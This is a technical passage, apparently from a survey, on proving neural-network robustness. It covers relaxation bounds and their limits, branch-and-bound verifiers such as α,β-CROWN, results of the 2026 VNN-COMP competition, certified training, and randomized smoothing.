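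For a sigmoid whose input lies between 0 and 2, the tangent at 1 gives an upper bound, and the line joining the curve's endpoints gives a lower bound. At 1, the upper bound equals the true output, 0.731, and the lower bound is 0.690. Zhang and colleagues report that such functions took only about 20% more computing time than ReLU.

Attention layers, the central component of transformer networks, are harder to bound because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and each product needs its own linear bounds. If x ≥ l and y ≥ k, then (x − l)(y − k) cannot be negative, which gives xy ≥ kx + ly − kl. The other limits of x and y give similar bounds. These bounds can be loose. When x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bound at x = y = 0 is −1, although the product is 0. Attention also turns scores into weights with the softmax function, so a verifier must bound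 exponentials and a division. The library behind α,β-CROWN supports transformers, according to Ladner and colleagues, but a sound bound on such a network may still be too loose to prove a claim.

### The barrier for one-neuron relaxations

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that any method that encloses each activation separately in a convex region can do no better than the tightest such regions allow. For a ReLU, that region is the triangle. Methods that solve the dual problem, an equivalent way of stating the optimisation, have the same limit.

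The team then measured how far this limit is from the truth. They solved the tightest relaxation exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on adversarial examples. With ε = 0.1, an attack made it misclassify 15.86% of the test digits. The tightest relaxation could only guarantee an error rate of at most 61.59%, and a much faster linear method guaranteed at most 71.34%.

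A weak attack could explain some of this gap, but not most of it. An exact solver with a limit of one hour per digit placed the true error between 16.25% and 34.37%, so the relaxation overstated the error by at least 27 percentage points. The barrier matters much more for some networks than for others. For a similar network that Salman and colleagues trained to suit a linear relaxation, the true error was 14.45% and the relaxation guaranteed an error of at most 17.24%.

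### Limits of joint relaxations

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that a relaxation is not always exact even if it covers many units at once, a question the triangle barrier leaves open. Their result applies even to the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which uses the exact convex hull of each layer. They checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

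One example network has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer outputs two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint, where the final output is 0, so any valid lower bound over that region is at most 0. The network's true minimum is 1. Scaling up the last layer makes this error arbitrarily large.

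The problem remains when a relaxation covers several layers together. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than one, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the relaxation fails, by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh. Relaxing the whole network at once would be exact, but it is as hard to compute as the original verification problem. Complete verifiers therefore also need branch and bound or another exact method.

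### Networks that are easy to certify

Despite these negative results, even interval bounds, the crudest relaxation, are nearly exact for a suitable network. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs and every tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network computes the function to within δ and has interval bounds within δ of the true bounds on every box.

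The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Each network ends with units that clip its output to the slice's height, so its interval error cannot exceed that height, and at most two slices contribute error to each bound. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

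In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) show a limit of interval bounds using three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. A perfectly robust network would keep each point's label at any distance below 1. Such networks exist, but interval arithmetic cannot certify any of them for every distance below 1. Each must output zero at −1 and 1, where the labels meet. The paper proves that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some smaller range strictly between them include that output. So for some distance below 1, the output bounds for inputs within that distance of 0 include zero, and the positive label cannot be certified.

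The two theorems are compatible because their quantifiers are in a different order. Take the function 1 − |x|, which has the right sign at all three points. Its lowest value within distance r of 0 is 1 − r, so a network from the 2019 theorem with δ smaller than 1 − r can be certified at that distance. As r approaches 1, δ must shrink, which requires a new network each time. For every distance below 1, some network can be certified with intervals, but no single network can be certified at all of these distances.

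For networks with one hidden layer, the limit also applies at a fixed distance. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval analysis cannot certify any such network at distance 0.5 on nine or more points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, however many units the layer has.

In 2023 Baader and colleagues asked which functions can be computed by a network whose bounds are exact on every box. For functions of one variable, interval bounds can be exact if the function only rises or only falls, but not for every convex function. CROWN-style bounds and the triangle can be exact for both classes. The triangle also allows more choice of network. For a convex function with ten bends and a flat section, 1,024 networks of a standard one-layer form have exact triangle bounds, whereas linear bounds with α fixed at 0 are exact for only one. Joint relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function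 of one variable, including the example's margin as a function of z.

For the two-variable function max(x, y), however, no finite ReLU network has exact triangle bounds on every box. Exact bounds on a single box are much easier to get. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − max(x, y)) equals the maximum, and even interval bounds give its exact range, from 0 to 1.

The same device certifies the example. Replace its margin with

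m′ = 0.25 + ReLU(m − 0.25).

Since m is never below 0.25, m′ equals m for every input, and the two networks compute the same function. Intervals now give m′ ≥ 0.25, because the added ReLU cannot be negative. Adding one unit therefore lets intervals certify the network exactly, although neither intervals nor linear bounds could certify the original.

This does not help to verify the original network, because the replacement leaves the function unchanged only if m ≥ 0.25, which is stronger than the claim to be proved. Applying the same formula to the altered network with the constant 0.75 would remove the counterexamples by changing the function. Mao and colleagues use this kind of clipping to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact for a given set of inputs. They note that the construction is impractical because it needs the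 exact bounds in advance.

The slicing construction of 2019 avoids this circularity but needs a grid over the whole input space. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, even two grid values per pixel give about 10^236 points. Wang and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists, even given a robust network to start from. Training can sometimes find networks that suit these bounds, but verification has to work on whatever network is given.

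## Exact verification by splitting into cases

The best linear bound on the example network's margin was −0.25, but the true minimum is 0.25. The bound is too low because it uses one straight line for both the flat and sloping halves of a ReLU's graph. A verifier can remove this error by treating the two halves as separate cases.

The margin is m = 1.25 − h₁ + 2·h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(z − 1), and z lies between −2 and 2. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases:

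- If z ≥ 0, then h₁ = z. The lower line h₂ ≥ α(z − 1) still applies, so m ≥ 1.25 − z + 2α(z − 1). With α = 1/2 the z terms cancel, which leaves m ≥ 0.25.
- If z ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is never negative, m ≥ 1.25.

Every input in the square belongs to at least one case, so the margin is at least 0.25 everywhere and the claim is true. The cases overlap at z = 0, but this does not affect the proof.

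### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set, and works through it as follows:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the case is finished.
2. If not, attack the case. An input with a margin of zero or less refutes the claim and ends the search.
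3. If the attack finds nothing, choose a unit that is still unstable in this case.
4. Put two new cases on the list, one in which the unit's sum is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero.
5. Repeat. When the list is empty, the claim is proved.

This procedure is complete for ReLU networks. Once a case fixes every unit as on or off, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs within that case, and a linear program finds the exact minimum. The splitting must end because the number of units is finite, although k unstable units can produce up to 2^k cases.

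In the altered example network, with the constant 0.75, the search finds a counterexample that the fast gradient sign method missed. The case z ≤ 0 has a margin of 0.75 and needs no further splitting. The case z ≥ 0 has a bound of −0.25, so the verifier splits it again, on h₂. For z between 0 and 1, the margin is then exactly 0.75 − z, which reaches its minimum of −0.25 at z = 1. The input (0.5, 0.5) gives z = 1 and so refutes the claim.

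Verifiers can split the input ranges instead of the ReLU units. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. Halving the range of each input once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2^3072 boxes for a CIFAR-10 image.

Bounds that take less compute usually require more cases than tighter bounds. In the example, a verifier that used only interval bounds and kept halving the range of z would need six pieces to prove the claim, two of them only 0.125 wide, while linear bounds needed two pieces.

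Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid never become exactly linear, however finely a verifier splits their range. Splitting further still makes the bounds more accurate, so the search can prove or disprove most claims, but it may run forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

### Carrying a split into the bounds

Each new case adds a constraint, such as z ≥ 0. A verifier could handle these constraints by solving a linear program for every case, but this is slow. β-CROWN, the β in α,β-CROWN, instead adds the constraint to the backward pass that computes linear bounds.

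Suppose the verifier had split the example on h₂. In the case z ≤ 1, h₂ is 0. With the original upper line for h₁, the bound is

m ≥ 1.25 − (z + 2)/2 = 0.25 − z/2.

Over the whole range of z, the right-hand side falls as low as −0.75, at z = 2. But z = 2 is not in this case. To take account of that, β-CROWN adds a multiple of the constraint:

m ≥ 0.25 − z/2 + β(z − 1), for any β ≥ 0.

This is valid because z − 1 is zero or negative throughout the case, so the added term never raises the right-hand side there. Outside the case, the term is positive and raises it. With β = 1/2, the z terms cancel and the bound is −0.25. The coefficient β is a Lagrange multiplier.

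In a deep network, when the backward pass reaches the split unit's layer, it adds β to the coefficient of that unit's sum if the case has the unit switched off, or subtracts β if the unit is switched on. It then continues to the inputs as before. Any β of zero or more gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust β by gradient ascent together with the α values. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of open cases in one pass on a graphics processor.

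The verifier can tighten its bounds further by using the constraint to update the limits of other units. If z is at most 1, then h₁ ≤ (z + 2)/3, which is lower than the original line over most of the case. The table shows how this affects both cases of the split on h₂.

| Case | Constraint ignored | Constraint added with β | Limits of h₁ also updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≤ 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
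| z ≥ 1 | −4.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Without updated limits, splitting on h₂ leaves both cases with the same bound as the unsplit problem. The verifier would have to split on h₁ as well, which gives four cases instead of two. A simple rule is to start with the unit that causes most of the relaxation's error. At the false minimum of the triangle relaxation, all the error came from h₁, so the rule would have picked h₁ first.

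Updating limits takes time because each limit needs its own bound calculation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, a method added to α,β-CROWN that year. Clip-and-Verify uses constraints to tighten the limits of hidden units and discard parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers say it cut problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a control system.

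### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Exact verification is older than these bounds. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail. Reluplex was designed to verify the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Its successor, Marabou, tries to reduce the total violation over all units to zero.

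A second early approach gives the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable unit with sum s between l and u and output h. The encoding adds a variable p, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·p, h ≤ s − l·(1 − p).

If p = 1, the constraints force h = s. If p = 0, they force h = 0 and s ≤ 0. The solver then runs its own branch and bound on the p variables. If p may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle relaxation, so in the example the solver starts from the bound of −0.25.

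Tighter limits l and u make this encoding easier to solve. α,β-CROWN still uses the encoding for some smaller networks, after computing l and u with its own linear bounds.

### Cutting planes and learned constraints

A cutting plane is an additional linear constraint that every real input satisfies but some false points of the relaxation violate. The joint constraint h₁ ≤ (z + 2 + 2·h₂)/3 from the previous section is one. It enters the bound in the same way as a split constraint, with a multiplier. Subtracting the nonnegative quantity (z + 2 + 2·h₂)/3 − h₁ from the margin removes h₁:

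m ≥ 1.25 − (z + 2)/3 + (4/3)·h₂.

The lower line h₂ ≥ (z − 1)/4 then gives m ≥ 0.25 for every z. This one cut proves the claim without splitting.

Useful cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of units. BICCOS, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN, derives them from the search. For example, if the verifier has proved that no counterexample has unit 3 on and unit 8 off, it can add p₃ ≤ p₈ to every remaining case. These constraints tighten the bounds early in the search and reduce the number of splits.

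NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a similar idea from programs that solve logical formulas. It records each combination of unit states it has ruled out and skips every later case that contains that combination.

### The 2026 competition

The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, in which thirteen tools took part, compared these methods on the same claims. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 claims about 467 networks. Each of these benchmarks needed votes from at least half of the participants to be included. An extended track had six more benchmarks.

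The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chose one of three machine types. One had 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two had fewer virtual processors and one graphics processor each. Ten tools ran on the type whose graphics processor had 24 GB of memory. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each claim, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours.

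Every benchmark counted equally toward the total, however many claims it contained, and tools received no bonus for speed. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scored 100 for it and the others scored proportionally, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Claims proved | Claims refuted | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
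| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the claims in the regular track. That figure owes something to the sentence benchmark, which supplied 1,080 of the claims and which both leading tools settled completely. On the other 23 benchmarks α,β-CROWN settled 91%.

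SuperSimple, which finished ninth, gives an idea of what splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a simple baseline that runs an attack, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack was therefore usually enough to refute a claim, but most proofs needed more than these bounds.

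The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, and the proposers of several image benchmarks had removed the claims that CROWN could prove by itself. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

### A verifier written with AI coding tools

Vibecheck, which came second, is by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. In their account, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, they call it "vibe-coded" and say they created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised α values. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

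More than half of Vibecheck's 65-point deficit came from one benchmark, a set of traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples on that benchmark, and Vibecheck found 22. The two tools tied on 13 of the other benchmarks, and the organisers penalised none of Vibecheck's answers.

The result is strong evidence that AI coding tools can produce a verifier close to the best that specialists have built over years. It does not show that a newcomer could do the same, because Bak's group also develops nnenum, which won the first competition in 2020, and so knew which methods to ask for and how to test the new verifier. In 2026 nnenum scored 489.3, although it entered only about half as many benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor.

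### What current verifiers can settle

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. Each of its 45 networks has five inputs and 300 hidden units, and the claims cover broad ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 claims, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

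The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Some of these claims cover changes to only a single pixel, while others cover changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each value could move, so we can conclude little from the result about how much distortion the network tolerates.

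The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If few inputs change, or each changes very little, most units are stable and need no splitting. The vision transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 parameters but were much harder than VGG16.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Allowed change | Claims | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five flight measurements | 186 | 186 |
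| MetaRoom | 0.5 to 7.4 million | tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 100 | 99 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 per pixel value | 200 | 123 |

The MetaRoom networks recognise objects in photographs of rooms. The claims to be verified cover camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 of a degree. A robot's camera will move much further than this in use, so a high success rate on these claims falls far short of a guarantee for a moving robot.

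The transformers were small even compared with the benchmark's other image networks. They had two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classified about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 123. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images for which they could find an adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also lost points for wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer count of claims proved.

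Some claims in other image benchmarks also remain unsettled. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the claims about networks that sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, and no tool proved any claims about the traffic-sign networks.

The ReluSplitter benchmark tests whether a verifier's results depend on how a network is built. It includes networks from earlier competitions, rewritten to compute the same functions with more unstable units. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 claims, some of which concern the original networks. SuperSimple's bounds proved only 28 of the 96 true claims. Splitting can therefore make up for a structure on which the bounds work poorly, but it takes more computation.

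Memory limits the size of network a verifier can handle, even before any splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs, processing 2,048 inputs at a time. This took about 27 GB on one graphics processor, more than the competition machines had. Dividing the weights and the bound calculations between two processors halved the memory each needed.

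The competition grew from seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 to 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, according to Kaulen and colleagues. VGG16 moved from the extended track to the regular track, so more teams evidently thought it worth attempting. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2026. NeuralSAT, listed with the same code version in both 2025 and 2026, fell from second place to fourth, partly because of penalties.

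Total scores don't measure how much the tools improved from year to year, because each score is relative to that year's best tool and the benchmarks change. The organisers suggest adding benchmarks to track this progress. The choice of benchmarks also affects scores within a single year. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and these may favour the kinds of network its tool handles well.

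### Training networks that are easier to prove robust

Verifiers do better on networks trained to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does on each training example. Adversarial training computes the loss on an altered input that an attack has found. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss.

With two classes, a common loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin m rises. For the example network it takes these values:

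- At the nominal input, where m = 1.25, the loss is 0.25.
- At the worst input in the square, where m = 0.25, it is 0.58.
- At the interval bound of −0.75, it is 1.14.

An attack tests only real inputs, so the loss it finds is at most the true worst case, 0.58. Interval bounds are never below the true worst case, and here they give a loss of 1.14. Training that reduces the interval loss makes the network more robust, easier to bound, or both. For example, the clipping unit from the previous section would reduce the interval loss from 1.14 to 0.58 without changing the function.

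Interval bounds suit training because they are cheap and training needs them millions of times. However, they overstate the danger so much that a network trained on them alone tends to lose accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes two losses:

L = (1 − λ)·L_attack + λ·L_interval, with λ between 0 and 1.

A larger λ makes the network easier to verify with branch and bound after training, but it also limits how freely the network can fit the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

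Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and checked each on 10,000 test images using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and its wide version has more units per layer. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
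| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network is of little practical use if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

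Timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the smaller one, 60.28% against 66.04%. But 1,433 of the wide network's images are undecided, and if all of them are robust, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%. The smaller network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so settling the comparison requires further verification.

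On CIFAR-10, timeouts were rarer at the larger ε, likely because training for a larger perturbation set gives the interval loss more weight, which leaves fewer units unstable. The competition's benchmark on certified training contained 60 claims about these six networks, including many deliberately chosen because they were slow to settle. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 within the competition's shorter time limits. SuperSimple found all 11 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but did not prove any of the claims.

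### The cost in accuracy

Certified training reduces standard accuracy much more at larger ε. On CIFAR-10, CNN-7 correctly classifies 83.54% of unaltered images when trained for ε = 2/255, but only 57.19% when trained for ε = 8/255.

The undefended classifier that Salvatore and colleagues attacked at 8/255 had a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. It differs in design from the certified network, so a comparison is only rough. Without attacks, the undefended network's accuracy is about 38 percentage points higher. If an attacker alters every image, the certified network still classifies at least 35.49% of them correctly. Its guaranteed accuracy exceeds the undefended network's accuracy only when attackers alter more than about half of all images.

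For most uses of image recognition, that is a poor trade-off. However, the calculation counts all errors equally, and an error that an attacker can cause at will may do far more harm than an ordinary one. The trade-off is also better at smaller distances. At ε = 2/255, CNN-7 has a standard accuracy about 11 points below the undefended network's and is proven robust on two thirds of the test images.

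## Certificates that hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing guarantees robustness without analyzing a network's weights. It replaces the network with a new classifier that makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Since the method needs only the network's answers, it works for networks of any size. However, the guarantee applies to the new classifier rather than the original network and has a small chance of being wrong.

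Researchers call the original network the base classifier, f, and the majority vote the smoothed classifier, g. For an input x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x. The noise is usually Gaussian, with an independent random number of standard deviation σ added to each input value.

### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then

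∀δ: if ‖δ‖₂ < R, then g(x + δ) = A, where R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

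Picturing the noisy copies of x as a cloud of points centred on x helps explain why the theorem is true. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If p = 0.99, f gives a wrong answer on at most 1% of the original cloud, and the worst f is the one whose wrong answers gain the most probability when the cloud moves. The points that gain the most lie furthest in the direction of δ, so the worst f answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and a different class on the other.

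For that classifier, the probability of A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, this probability falls to 63% after a move of length 1 and to 50% at length 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same p gives A at least as high a probability after the same move.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if p is all we know about f. When the probability p_B of the runner-up class is also known, the radius becomes (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this raises the radius from 0.13 to 0.38.

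### Whose robustness the theorem guarantees

The altered example network, with the constant 0.75, shows the difference between f and g. The network gives the wrong label when z = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.75 and 1.25. At the nominal input (0, 0), with σ = 0.5, noise moves z into that range about 10.6% of the time, so p is about 0.894 and R is about 0.62.

The input (0.4, 0.4) lies within this radius, and the base network mislabels it. The guarantee still holds, because the smoothed classifier gives (0.4, 0.4) the right label with about 73% of the vote. The strip is so narrow that it gets at most 28% of the vote for any input, so the smoothed classifier is right everywhere and its true radius is infinite. The theorem gives only 0.62 because p is the only information about the network that it uses.

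### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common answer, A, as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many times it returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
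4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f returns A on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is about 0.989, which gives a radius of 1.145, compared with 1.163 for the observed share of 0.99. If f returns A on 990 of 1,000 copies, the observed share is the same but the radius falls to about 0.99.

The number of samples also caps the radius, even for a classifier that always returns the same class. If all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the bound on p is α^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius reaches its maximum of 3.8σ.

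Predicting a class takes fewer samples than certifying a radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The theorem guarantees that the winning class stays the same within the certified radius, but a perturbation just inside that radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so an attacker may be able to make the procedure abstain more often.

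### What the small probability refers to

The result of the sampling procedure is a statement about every perturbation:

With probability at least 1 − α over the noise samples, the procedure either abstains or returns a class A and a radius R such that g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

The probability applies only to the estimate of p. If the estimated bound is at or below the true p, no counterexample exists within R. If the bound is too high, the radius may be too large. Across 10,000 images with α = 0.001, up to ten bounds will be too high on average, and there is no way to tell which ones. A smaller α reduces this risk and shrinks the radius only slightly. In the example with 99,000 votes, lowering α to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.145 to about 1.135.

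A claim that most perturbations are harmless is much weaker than a claim that all of them are. It says that a perturbation drawn at random from the set leaves the label unchanged with probability at least 1 − α, which can be true even when some perturbations in the set change the label. For example, suppose a classifier labels a CIFAR-10 image "cat" unless its 3,072 pixel values rise by more than 10 in total. If each value changes independently by a uniformly random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the total change has a standard deviation of about 1, so it exceeds 10 less than once in 10^21 draws. But raising every value by 1/255 raises the total by about 12 and changes the label.

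Smoothing exposes this weakness. With exact probabilities it gives the classifier a radius of only 0.18, which is the true distance to its boundary.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 such images would take over 1,500 hours of GPU time. It instead uses a second network to predict the vote shares directly, and calibration data to convert those predictions into radii.

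This kind of calibration, called conformal, usually limits the average error rate over inputs similar to the calibration data, whereas sampling limits the risk for each input separately. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also accepts averaged guarantees in return for less computation. They are better suited to estimating certified accuracy over a data set than to making a decision about one image, because the errors may be concentrated on an unusual kind of input.

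The base classifier must also be accurate on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified 41.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 when training included noise, but only 0.8% when it did not. Another solution is to run each noisy copy through a denoiser before classifying it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the network together form a base classifier.

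A larger σ allows larger certified radii, but the added noise hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ can vary between inputs as long as it is constant within each certified region.

### Limits on the largest change to a pixel

Smoothing gives weaker guarantees when perturbations are measured, as in earlier sections, by the largest change to any input value. If each of d values changes by up to ε, the Euclidean length of the perturbation can reach ε·√d, so a radius of R guarantees robustness only up to ε = R/√d. For the radius of 1.16, this is about 5/255 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. On an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it is less than 1/255, the smallest possible change to a value in a digital image.

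Three papers from 2020 show that changing the kind of noise cannot remove this dependence on d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. Their proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the values, like the "cat" example. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, which varies by about σ·√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by ε·d, so the shift exceeds the noise once ε passes about σ/√d.

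For two classes and this largest-change distance, their bound is

ε ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, no such noise can guarantee a radius of more than about 2.3/255 on the ImageNet image. The limit for uniform noise is even tighter and shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) dropped the assumption of independence. To guarantee a fixed ε for every base classifier, the noise in 99% of the pixels must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε·√d, so it eventually overwhelms the image as d increases. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) also allows the noise distribution to depend on the input. It requires only that some base classifier can still distinguish inputs that are far apart, and concludes that Gaussian noise is optimal for this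 distance up to a constant factor.

These limits are less severe when extra pixels only add resolution because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image becomes four times finer in each direction, √d grows by a factor of four, but averaging blocks of 16 pixels also cuts the noise to a quarter. σ can therefore be four times larger, which leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. The limits also apply only to methods that use no information about f except its vote shares, so a method that used other information about the network could do better.

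### Results for images

The best recent results use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model and train the classifier on the cases the model cleans worst. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to do both the cleaning and the classification. The table gives certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius.

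| Data | Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | – | 29% |
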